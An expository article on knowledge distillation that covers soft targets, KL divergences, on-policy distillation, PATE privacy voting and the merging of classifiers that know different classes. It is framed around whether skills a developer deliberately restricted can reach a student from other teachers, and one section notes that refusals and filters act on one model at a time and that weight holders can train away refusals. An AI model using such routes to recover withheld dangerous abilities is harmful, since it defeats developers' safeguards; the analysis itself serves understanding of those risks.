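# Distillation from several teacher models and the transfer of restricted skills

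## What distillation is and what a student can take from a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to save money, because large models are slow and expensive to run, and a small model trained on a large one's answers can perform nearly as well at a much lower cost. A student can also learn from several teachers, each good at something different, and end up with a combination of abilities that no single teacher has. This is useful for abilities such as French and algebra, but it is a problem when a developer has deliberately kept a dangerous ability out of a model and other teachers can supply it.

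In 2006, Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that one small model could learn what an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged) had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generalised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and called it distillation.

### Soft targets and temperature

A network that classifies images computes a score, called a logit, for every possible class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

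$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a handwritten 2 gets a logit of 10 for "2", 5 for "3" and 1 for "7", and ignore the other digits. The probabilities come out like this:

| Temperature | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.652 | 0.240 | 0.108 |
| 20 | 0.414 | 0.322 | 0.264 |

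An ordinary label for this image records only that it is a 2. The teacher's probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues call soft targets, also show that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. Another 2 might look more like a 7. At temperature 1, the probabilities for 3 and 7 are so close to zero that this information has almost no effect on training. A higher temperature raises these probabilities, so the information has more effect.

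In distillation, researchers run a set of inputs, called the transfer set, through the teacher at a high temperature. They train the student, at the same temperature, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, then set the student's temperature back to 1. The transfer set needs no labels, although Hinton and colleagues got better results when they had labels and gave them a small weight in the training.

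"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" includes a speech-recognition experiment that shows how much information soft targets hold. A network trained on the full data with ordinary labels classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly. When trained on only 3% of the data, the network reached 44.5% with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets from a model trained on the full data.

### The digit that was missing

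MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A large network that Hinton and colleagues trained on it made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at temperature 20.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student still had an output for "3", and the teacher still assigned some probability to "3" for every remaining image. This student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it classified about 87% of the 3s correctly. Most of the errors on 3s occurred because the bias for "3", a constant added to that class's logit, had become much too low in training without any 3s. Hinton and colleagues raised this bias by 3.5 and changed nothing else. The student then made 109 errors, 14 of them on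 3s, so it classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly.

A harsher version of the experiment trained the student only on 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of the test set wrong, which fell to 13.2% after the biases for "7" and "8" were lowered by 7.6. A network that could only answer "7" or "8" would get about 80% wrong, so even before the correction this student had learned a good deal about the other eight digits.

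The likely explanation is that digits share strokes. When a sloppy 5 or 8 looks a little like a 3, the teacher assigns a higher probability to "3". Over about 54,000 images, the student learns which strokes raise that probability and which lower it, and a real 3 contains many of the strokes that raise it.

Hinton and colleagues chose the bias corrections that scored best on the test set, which inflates the corrected figures. An informal reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, avoided this by raising the bias until the student's average probability for "3" matched the share of 3s in the training data. In a single run, this raised the student's accuracy on the test 3s from 91.88% to 97.82%, compared with 97.43% for its teacher. The correction can therefore be chosen without using the test set, as long as the frequency of 3s is known.

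The bigger reservation is that the result may not extend to other skills. The teacher was trained on thousands of 3s, the student already had an output for that digit, and the ten digits share a small set of strokes. A model's answers about cooking may not carry comparable information about its skill in chemistry.

### From labels to text

A language model is also a classifier. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, and repeats. The teacher's probabilities can therefore serve as soft targets at every position in a text.

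In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained machine translation students to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. They also tried a cruder method, in which the teacher translated each sentence and the student learned from the translations alone, as if a person had written them. This beat word-by-word matching from English to German and did about as well from Thai to English, even though the single translation held on average only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability in their German–English data. Most current training on another model's answers descends from the cruder method.

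Matching probabilities needs a measure of how far apart two sets of them are. Write $p_T(a)$ and $p_S(a)$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $a$ after the same text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a p_T(a)\log\frac{p_T(a)}{p_S(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a p_S(a)\log\frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)}$$

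Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student copies the teacher exactly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that Hinton's soft-target loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which the student cannot change.

The direction matters when the student is too small to copy everything. Take a teacher that finds answers A and B equally good and nearly rules out C, and compare two imperfect students (lower divergence is better):

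| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student that settles on A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student that spreads evenly | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL weights errors by the teacher's probabilities, so it heavily penalizes a student that neglects B. Reverse KL weights them by the student's probabilities, so it heavily penalizes putting a third of the probability on a bad answer but only lightly penalizes ignoring B. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that reverse KL suits text generation because a small student cannot cover everything a large teacher might write, and forward KL makes it produce text that the teacher never would. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) found that the better choice varies with the task, and that reverse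 KL makes the student's answers less diverse.

### Whose text the student trains on

A student trained on the teacher's text is trained to continue only what the teacher wrote. In use, it continues its own text, including any mistakes, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike any it was trained on. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ can lead to a total error of order $\epsilon n^2$ over $n$ steps.

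On-policy distillation has the student write the text instead. The teacher reads the student's answer in one pass and returns the log-probability it would have given each token. The penalty on token $x_t$ is

$$\log p_S(x_t) - \log p_T(x_t),$$

and training makes heavily penalised tokens less likely. Averaged over what the student writes, this penalty is the reverse KL. Forward KL works on the student's text as well, if the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives are available; Agarwal and colleagues treat the direction of the KL and the source of the text as separate settings. With T5 models, on-policy training improved their students by roughly twice as much as the older methods did on summarisation, translation and arithmetic.

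On-policy distillation can also take much less compute than reinforcement learning, in which the model gets one reward for a whole attempt. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* quotes results from the developers of the Qwen3 models, where a model scored 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

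In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only the tokens that the student writes, so it may never score the one it would have preferred. Thinking Machines Lab therefore first trained its student on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on the same kind of problems, and then switched to on-policy distillation, which took it to 70%. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, 2026) shows mathematically that text from the teacher is enough to reveal the teacher's preferences, while scores on the student's choices may not be. For a skill that the student lacks altogether, teacher-written text looks like the better starting point.

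### Three levels of access

Which of these methods someone can use depends on how much of the teacher they can see.

| Access to the teacher | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Weights | Everything below, plus matching the teacher's internal activations, starting the student from the teacher's weights, and training the teacher further |
| Token probabilities | Soft targets, forward and reverse KL, and on-policy distillation if the teacher will score the student's text |
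| Text only | Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, or building a reward out of its answers and criticisms |

A developer has all three levels for its own models, and everyone has them for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. An outsider usually gets only text from a closed model, although accounts differ. *EvoOPD* (2026) describes GPT and Gemini as generally exposing only text, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) rules out token-by-token KL with Claude as teacher because Claude's interface gives no next-token probabilities. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) says many frontier interfaces expose the top 20 logits. Even those are not enough for on-policy distillation if the interface gives them only for tokens the teacher wrote itself.

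For an outsider who has only the teacher's text, the soft target at each position shrinks to a single token with probability 1, and the training becomes ordinary fine-tuning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Thinking Machines Lab points out that text sampled from the teacher still leads to the same objective on average. However, the outsider needs more samples, and can need far more for rare outputs, because a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples. Hinton's student would probably have learned very little about 3s from a teacher that returned only its top answer, because such a teacher almost never answers "3" to a picture of something else.

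Outsiders who have only a teacher's text can do somewhat better than plain fine-tuning. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator scored highly. On a test of chat answers graded by GPT-4o, this raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for plain fine-tuning and 51.7 for the teacher. The untrained student was already within two points of the teacher, so the test can hardly have measured most of the difference between them, and the result doesn't show that the student caught up with GPT-5-Chat.

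### Several teachers, and skills held back

A developer with more than one teacher has to decide how to turn their outputs into one training signal. The developer can combine the outputs by vote, which makes sense when all the teachers were trained on the same task with different data. The developer can also join the teachers' answers, so that a teacher that recognises cats and dogs and another that recognises cars and lorries produce a student that recognises all four. Or the developer can send each question to one specialist, a model with further training in a single domain such as mathematics or coding. Hinton and colleagues trained 61 specialist image classifiers in 2015, but had not yet shown that they could distil them back into a single network.

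A developer has four main ways to restrict a skill, meaning to prevent users from using a dangerous ability. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests, but the ability can remain in the weights. An output filter is a separate program, often another model, that checks answers and blocks the dangerous ones without changing the model that wrote them. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the ability while keeping the rest. Data filtering removes material about the subject from the data before training.

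If an outsider has only text access, a working filter and a reliable refusal have much the same effect, because both keep the dangerous answer out of the transfer set. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filter and train it to stop refusing. Unlearning and filtering the training data both target what the weights contain, so they matter most for models that a developer plans to release.

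But all four act on one model at a time. Removing the 3s from the transfer set filtered only the student's data. This did not keep the student from learning to recognize 3s, because the teacher could recognize them and its probabilities for other digits carried information about them.

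## The PATE experiments with teachers trained on separate parts of a dataset

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is a distillation method designed to protect privacy by keeping some of what the teachers have learned out of the student. A model trained on hospital records can memorise details of individual patients, and attackers can sometimes recover them. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) wanted a student that learns what many records have in common and almost nothing that depends on a single record.

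The developer splits the private data into parts with no records in common and trains one teacher on each part. The teachers then vote on labels for unlabeled public examples. The developer adds random noise to the vote counts, trains the student on the winning labels, and publishes only the student. Because each record is used to train only one teacher, changing it can change at most one vote per example. The privacy loss depends on the number of labels used to train the student and does not grow when people use the student.

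### A vote among 250 teachers

The label for a public example $x$ is

$$f(x) = \arg\max_j \left\{ n_j(x) + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma) \right\}$$

Here $n_j(x)$ is the number of teachers that vote for label $j$, and $\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is a random draw, made separately for each label, from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. Papernot and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05, which makes the draws 20 votes away from zero on average. If the top label leads another by $\Delta$ votes, the noise puts the other label ahead with probability

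$$\frac{2 + \gamma\Delta}{4\,e^{\gamma\Delta}}$$

Here are two possible votes among 250 teachers:

| | Votes | Chance that the runner-up finishes ahead | Same chance if one teacher switches to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement | 230 for "2", 12 for "7", 8 for "3" | 0.0060% | 0.0065% |
| Near tie | 120 for "4", 115 for "9", 15 for "7" | 43.8% | 46.3% |

When the teachers agree, one teacher's vote barely affects the result, so the winning label reveals almost nothing about that teacher's data. In the near-tie example, one vote changes the probabilities by 2.5 percentage points. Without noise, a single record could decide a tied vote outright.

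Differential privacy is the standard way to measure this kind of leak. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The term $\delta$ is the tiny chance of failure that the privacy guarantee allows, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 2$, one record can make a result about 7 times as likely, and with $\varepsilon = 8$ about 3,000 times. Every vote increases the total $\varepsilon$. By the theorem in the 2016 paper, one vote at $\gamma = 0.05$ has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.1 (the paper's evaluation section inconsistently gives 0.05), and a general rule for combining these values gives $\varepsilon \approx 5.8$ for 100 votes. Papernot and colleagues reduced this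 to 2.04 on MNIST by calculating smaller values for votes on which the teachers strongly agreed.

### Answering only when the teachers agree

A near tie costs the most privacy, and its winning label is also the most likely to be wrong. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, therefore added a check before each vote. The student gets a label only if

$$\max_j n_j(x) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_1^2) \ge T$$

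where $T$ is a threshold, usually 60% to 80% of the number of teachers, and $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_1^2)$ is normally distributed noise. If the top count falls short, the student skips the example. If it passes, the teachers' votes go through a noisy count as before, but with less noise than in the check. The count also uses normal instead of Laplace noise, because very large draws are rarer. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) later compared a wider family of noise distributions for PATE and found the normal one close to the best.

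For MNIST, the threshold was 200 votes and $\sigma_1$ was 150. In the two votes above, the strong agreement would pass the check 58% of the time and the near tie 30%, so the check favours agreement but still lets many weak votes through. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the threshold was 300 votes but there were only 250 teachers, so even a unanimous vote would pass only 40% of the time. The check separates strong votes from weak ones better with thousands of teachers, because the same privacy then needs less noise relative to the counts.

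Both papers used the same 250 teachers for each dataset:

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the private data | 99.18% | 92.80% |
| Single teacher, on average | 83.86% | 83.18% |
| Noisy vote of all 250 teachers (2016) | 93.18% | 87.79% |
| Student, fewer labels (2016) | 98.00% (100 labels, $\varepsilon$ = 2.04) | 82.72% (500 labels, $\varepsilon$ = 5.04) |
| Student, 1,000 labels (2016) | 98.10% ($\varepsilon$ = 8.03) | 90.66% ($\varepsilon$ = 8.19) |
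| Student with the agreement check (2018) | 98.5% (286 labels, $\varepsilon$ = 1.97) | 91.6% (3,098 labels, $\varepsilon$ = 4.96) |

The value of $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$ for MNIST and $10^{-6}$ for SVHN. On SVHN, the agreement check let the student use three times as many labels as the best 2016 student, with a much smaller privacy loss.

Most of the students were more accurate than the teachers' vote they learned from, which can be explained by what else they trained on. The 2016 MNIST student had 9,000 public images, only 100 of them labelled. Its semi-supervised method also used the unlabelled images, so it could learn much of the structure of handwritten digits without the teachers. Its 98% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much it learned from them. Papernot and colleagues also tested this student on only 1,000 images, so the difference between 98.00% and 98.10% is one image.

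### What only one teacher has learned

A vote removes whatever only one teacher has learned, whether that is a patient's diagnosis or a useful skill. Suppose one teacher recognises a rare symbol and the other 249 all mistake it for the same common one. With the 2016 noise, the correct label beats the common one about once in 67,000 votes. A label that no teacher chose would beat the common one about once in 71,000 votes, so the one correct teacher has almost no effect.

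Splitting the data also leaves each teacher with fewer examples of rare classes. If a dataset has 100 examples of some class, a single model trained on the whole dataset gets all 100. If the developer splits the dataset at random into 250 parts, about 167 of the teachers get none, and most of the others get one or two, which is seldom enough to learn the class.

Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021), in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, tested whether such one-off information reaches the student. They gave 1,000 training images wrong labels, each in the data of a single teacher, then tried to tell from the finished student which of two wrong labels each image had carried. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a student with 69.9% accuracy leaked little, and the attack implied an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 to 1.0. A model of similar accuracy, trained on labels with noise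 added directly, leaked more, with an $\varepsilon$ of 2.8 to 3.5. The mathematical bound for the PATE student was an $\varepsilon$ of 715, which is too large to be a useful guarantee, so the evidence for its privacy comes from the attack, and a better attack might find more leakage.

The same filter can reduce accuracy on unusual but correct examples. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues tried PATE on 65 million images of 150 typed symbols, with 5,000 teachers. Some symbols were at least five times as common as others, and at least 10% of the labels were wrong. The student reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a model trained on all the private images. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because the student needs many more queries to collect labels for the rare symbols, and because the teachers agree only weakly on mislabelled images, so those queries use more of the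 privacy budget. Malek and colleagues found that when the threshold exceeds about 75% of the teachers, only the easiest examples pass and the student gets worse, even with no noise.

A student trained on soft targets might still learn an answer that only a few teachers gave, because that answer keeps a small probability. Papernot and colleagues tried soft targets in 2016 with 50 teachers trained on SVHN, giving the student the teachers' combined probabilities without noise. The student became more accurate, but not enough to justify the extra privacy loss, so PATE students get only the winning label.

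### How many parts to make

More teachers make a vote more robust to noise. If the top label leads by 60% of the teachers, its lead is 6 votes with 10 teachers and 150 votes with 250. With noise averaging 20 votes, the runner-up overtakes a 6-vote lead 43% of the time and a 150-vote lead 0.13% of the time. With 250 teachers, the developer can therefore add enough noise to hide any one teacher's vote and still usually get the right label.

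But each teacher gets less data. Splitting MNIST's 60,000 training images into 250 parts leaves 240 images per teacher, which is why a typical teacher gets 84% right while a model trained on all the images gets 99%. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy because the teachers make different mistakes, but it works less well on harder tasks. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so 100 teachers would have about five labelled images per class each. When Malek and colleagues went from 20 teachers to 100, the accuracy of the vote fell from 74.0% to 55.0% and the student's from 69.9% to 50.0%. They also added more noise relative to the number of teachers, so the smaller parts explain only some of the drop.

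### Why the public examples must resemble the private ones

The student trains only on the public examples, so these have to cover what it is supposed to learn. If they contain no 3s, the student gets almost no labels for that digit and, unlike Hinton's student, has no soft targets to make up for the gap. The teachers are also likely to disagree about public examples that look unlike anything in the private data, and the agreement check then discards many of them.

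The image experiments hardly test how well PATE works when the public examples differ from the private ones, because the two were about as similar as possible. The public images for MNIST and SVHN came from the test sets of the same collections, and Malek and colleagues used the private images themselves with the labels removed. Someone who holds private medical scans may not have public images that similar to them.

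### Votes on text

Training hundreds of language models would be expensive, but prompts can replace the separate teachers. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) put examples from each part of the private data into a separate prompt for the same language model, counted the model's answers as votes on labels for public texts, and applied the 2018 agreement check.

Writing text is harder than labelling it, because a sentence can continue in many good ways and the teachers' votes scatter among them. SeqPATE, a variant described in the survey *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024), combines the teachers' probabilities for the next word or word fragment (token) instead of counting votes. Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hot PATE*, point out a weakness in any method that uses only the average. In one case, each of 10,000 teachers gives a word a probability of 2%. In another,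 200 of the teachers are certain of a word and the rest rule it out. Both words have the same average probability and get about 200 votes, although the first is common knowledge and the second may come from a few people's records.

The solution is to have all teachers use the same random numbers when they pick a word. Teachers with identical probabilities then always pick the same word. The word to which every teacher gives a 2% probability gets all 10,000 votes in about 2% of the draws, while the word known to only 200 teachers can never get more than 200 votes. A high threshold now lets the first word through and blocks the second.

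Cohen and colleagues tested this with an invented fact that Llama-3-8B could not have learned in training. Each of 10,000 prompts listed the numbers that somebody on "planet Z" eats for breakfast. Every list contained the same 20 or 100 shared numbers and one private number. When the teachers picked independently from lists with 100 shared numbers, no number averaged more than 3% of the votes. When they used the same random numbers to pick, at least one number got over 25% in most draws. A threshold of 2,000 votes then still let through 20% of all votes cast, whereas independent picks needed a threshold of 250 or lower to do the same. By chance, about a dozen prompts had the same private number, far too few to reach either threshold without votes from other prompts. Cohen and colleagues measured how much of the shared information passed but did not try to extract the private numbers, so the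 case for protection rests on the design of the method.

A privacy guarantee also doesn't stop a model from producing particular content. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, trained 128 versions of the small language model GPT-2 on overlapping parts of a dataset and used their votes to decide how much noise each token needed. They made some versions memorise a planted string. At one privacy setting, the output gave no measurable clue whether the version in use had memorised the string, but the system still produced it about equally often in both cases. Each record in this scheme is in half of the parts, so the string was shared far more widely than a record in PATE, which only one teacher sees. For the same reason, PATE would not filter out a dangerous ability that most of its teachers share.

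## Combining classifiers that each know different classes

All the teachers in PATE learned the same classes, so PATE could combine their predictions by vote. But often no single teacher covers every class. One hospital may have scans of diseases that another never sees, and privacy rules may stop them from pooling their data. A developer who wants one classifier for all the diseases then has only the hospitals' trained models and some unlabelled scans.

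### The joining rule

Vongkulbhisal, Vinayavekhin and Visentini-Scarzanella (2019), in *Unifying Heterogeneous Classifiers with Distillation*, derived a rule for this case. Imagine an ideal classifier that gives each class $l$ on the full list a probability $q(l)$. Teacher $i$ covers only the classes in a set $L_i$, and its probabilities must add up to 1 within that set. If the teacher is accurate, its probabilities are the ideal ones, scaled up to make that sum:

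$$p_i(l) = \frac{q(l)}{\sum_{k \in L_i} q(k)}$$

The denominator is the same for every class the teacher covers, so it cancels when we divide one class's probability by another's:

$$\frac{p_i(a)}{p_i(b)} = \frac{q(a)}{q(b)}$$

So a teacher fixes the ratios between its own classes and nothing else.

Suppose teacher A covers cats and dogs, and teacher B covers dogs and foxes. For some picture, A gives cat 0.8 and dog 0.2, which makes a cat four times as likely as a dog. B gives dog 0.5 and fox 0.5, which makes a fox exactly as likely as a dog. The three classes are therefore in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, and dividing by 6 gives the joint answer:

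| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.8 | 0.2 | not covered |
| Teacher B | not covered | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joining rule | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Average, with 0 for classes not covered | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The last row shows the result of ordinary distillation if the developer enters a zero for every missing class. This treats A as if it had given "fox" zero probability, when "fox" was not one of its classes.

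Real teachers also contradict each other. Say one teacher makes a cat twice as likely as a dog, another makes a dog twice as likely as a fox, and a third makes cats and foxes equally likely. The first two ratios imply that a cat is four times as likely as a fox, so no $q$ fits all three. Vongkulbhisal and colleagues then choose the $q$ that minimises

$$J(q) = -\sum_i \sum_{l \in L_i} p_i(l) \log \frac{q(l)}{\sum_{k \in L_i} q(k)}$$

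which here gives cat 0.41, dog 0.33 and fox 0.26. If the student is a neural network, the developer can skip the separate calculation of $q$ and use this formula directly as the training loss, with the student's own probabilities in place of $q$.

### Results when classes overlap

Vongkulbhisal and colleagues tested the rule on three collections of photographs: ImageNet (mostly objects and animals), LSUN (scenes and rooms) and Places365 (kinds of places). In each ImageNet and Places365 trial, they drew 20 to 50 classes and trained 10 to 20 teachers, each on 5 to 15 of those classes. The LSUN trials were smaller. The teachers had 50 to 200 labelled images per class. The student had a large set of unlabelled images, many of which showed none of the trial's classes.

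These are the average accuracies over 50 trials per dataset for VGG16, one of the two student networks. "Balanced" means that training gave extra weight to classes with low average probability in the joined labels.

| | ImageNet | LSUN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the teachers' labelled data | 72.1% | 66.6% | 55.3% |
| Zeros for missing classes | 55.4% | 53.1% | 43.9% |
| Zeros, balanced | 66.3% | 63.4% | 52.8% |
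| Joining rule | 69.1% | 64.8% | 54.8% |
| Joining rule, balanced | 69.3% | 65.1% | 55.5% |

The joining rule comes within 3 points of the model that had all the labels. But balancing alone recovers most of the performance lost to the zeros, probably because a class that few teachers cover gets zeros from all the others, and balancing compensates by giving that class more weight. When every teacher covered every class, ordinary distillation did about as well as the new methods, so the missing classes caused the loss in performance.

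I would read the small gap with some caution... 

The benchmark model had only the teachers' few labelled images, while the student saw many more images without labels. The student and teachers also started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so on that dataset the student's starting weights came from labelled examples of every class.

The experiment also had plenty of overlap. With 15 teachers covering 10 of 35 classes each, about four teachers cover any given class.

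### When the teachers share no class

The cat, dog and fox example works only because both teachers cover dogs. Replace B with a teacher that covers foxes and wolves and gives each 0.5. Let $s$ be the probability that the picture shows one of A's classes at all. The joint answer is then

$$\text{cat } 0.8s, \quad \text{dog } 0.2s, \quad \text{fox } 0.5(1-s), \quad \text{wolf } 0.5(1-s)$$

Every value of $s$ between 0 and 1 fits both teachers perfectly. At $s = 0.9$ the picture is probably a cat, and at $s = 0.1$ it is almost certainly a fox or a wolf. A third teacher that covered dogs and foxes would determine $s$, because a chain of shared classes connects all the ratios. Without such a chain, the developer has to get $s$ another way.

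In *Amalgamating Knowledge towards Comprehensive Classification*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018) took on this harder case. They joined the teachers' logits into one list and trained the student to reproduce it. This settles $s$ by assuming that a logit of 10 means the same from one teacher as from another, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Adding 5 to all of A's logits leaves A's own probabilities unchanged but multiplies the odds in favour of A's classes in the combined list by about 148.

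Shen and colleagues also used the teachers' internal activations, which requires access to their weights. At each layer, they compressed both teachers' activations into a smaller set and trained the student's matching layer to produce it. Then they trained all the layers together on the joined scores.

They split each of four datasets at random into two halves with no class in common, and trained one teacher on each half:

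| | Dogs (120 breeds) | Birds (200 species) | Aircraft (100 variants) | Cars (196 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teachers, highest score wins | 43.5% | 41.4% | 47.1% | 37.8% |
| Student trained on joined scores only | 10.4% | 30.0% | 39.9% | 17.0% |
| Student trained on activations, then scores | 45.3% | 42.6% | 49.4% | 40.6% |

The student trained with the full method outperformed the two teachers combined, at about 60% of their total size. The student in the second row, trained with plain distillation, did very poorly, but it learned from scratch, while the teachers started from networks trained on ImageNet.

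On dogs, the student got about 60% right when choosing only among the breeds in the correct half, slightly better than the teachers did on their own halves. Its accuracy over all 120 breeds was 45.3%. So for about a quarter of the pictures it classified correctly within the right half, some breed from the other half got a higher score. Any classifier loses some accuracy when the number of options doubles, so joining the two halves doesn't explain the whole drop.

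The main paper doesn't include a model trained on all the labels for comparison. *Contrastive Knowledge Amalgamation for Unsupervised Image Classification* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2023) includes one for the same four datasets, but it uses stronger networks and a different method. Its model trained on all the labels averaged 82.1%, and its best student averaged 78.5%.

### Confident answers about unfamiliar inputs

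Trusting whichever teacher is more confident is an unreliable way to estimate $s$, because classifiers are often confident about classes they weren't trained on. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier is often confident about a fox when it should be unsure.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed why this very common type of network can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so if we keep scaling up an input, the gaps between the logits eventually grow in proportion. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995, even though the input is now less like the training data.

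This argument doesn't directly cover inputs from classes a teacher has never seen, since a photograph of a fox is not a scaled-up photograph of a cat. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this case with text in *Model Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Amalgamation for Pre-Trained Language Models*. They split the topics of a news dataset between two teachers and gave both teachers 1,000 articles. The teacher that had never seen an article's topic was often almost certain of its answer too.

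Overlap between the teachers doesn't fully protect against this. When the original teachers A and B are shown a fox, B correctly gives fox 0.999 and dog 0.001. If A gives cat and dog 0.5 each, the joining rule gives fox a probability of 0.998. But if A gives cat 0.999 and dog 0.001, the rule gives cat and fox almost exactly 0.5 each. A's baseless certainty about cat affects the result because the rule compares cat with fox through dog, the one class that the teachers share.

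Li and colleagues' solution was to run each teacher 16 times on the same text, each time with a random 10% of its units switched off. A teacher that knows the topic gives much the same answer every time, while the other teacher's answers vary. The student then learns from the teacher whose averaged answer is least uncertain, and examples on which the teachers are about equally certain count for less. On four text datasets, each with its classes split between two teachers, the results were:

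| | News topics (AG News) | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the labels | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Both teachers, highest score wins | 59.8% | 73.9% |
| Method of Shen and colleagues | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| Method of Vongkulbhisal and colleagues | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Repeated runs with units switched off | 87.0% | 87.9% |

The joining rule reaches 82% here even though it does not determine $s$ at all when the teachers share no class. This is probably because its loss pushes scores apart only within each teacher's set of classes. A confident teacher pushes them further apart, so its favourite class tends to end up with the highest score overall. Confidence therefore takes the place of $s$, with the weakness just described.

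The problem is easier to fix before the teachers finish training. Hinton's specialists had an extra "dustbin" class for everything outside their specialty, which supplies $s$ directly. If A gives cat 0.08, dog 0.02 and "other" 0.90, and B gives fox 0.45, wolf 0.45 and "other" 0.10, the four named classes already add up to 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra class stops a network from becoming arbitrarily confident far from its training data. But as Vongkulbhisal and colleagues point out, training a teacher with a dustbin class requires collecting a lot of general data, and someone who downloads a finished classifier can't assume it has such a class.

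### Data spread across many holders

In federated learning, many data holders, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. The standard method averages the weights of the holders' models. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) adds a distillation step. In each round, some of the holders train the current model on their own data and send the result to a server. The server averages the weights, then trains the averaged model on unlabelled images to match the mean of the logits from the holders' models.

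Lin and colleagues tested this with 20 holders on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used unlabelled images from CIFAR-100 as the transfer set. After 100 rounds, the shared model reached 80.7% accuracy when the classes were spread somewhat unevenly among the holders and 71.4% when they were spread very unevenly. Averaging the weights alone gave at best 78.6% and 68.4%. A model trained on all the data in one place reached 86%. They also derived a bound on the error of the combined holders, and this bound grows as each holder's data becomes less like the data as a whole.

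Uneven data causes errors here because every holder's model has an output for all ten classes, including those it has never seen. If a holder has no pictures of frogs, training lowers its model's score for "frog" on every input, much as the bias for "3" fell in Hinton's student. Averaging then treats that low score as evidence against a frog, which is the same mistake as entering zeros for missing classes.

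In *Who to Trust?*, Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this gets worse. They gave each of 20 holders between two and nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, averaged the holders' predictions on unlabelled images, and trained the holders' models on those averages. They also tried a weighted average that gives a holder more weight when its logits for an image resemble its logits for its own labelled data.

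| Classes per holder | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 21.7% | 41.9% | 65.3% | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| Weighted average | 38.3% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 73.9% | 75.0% |

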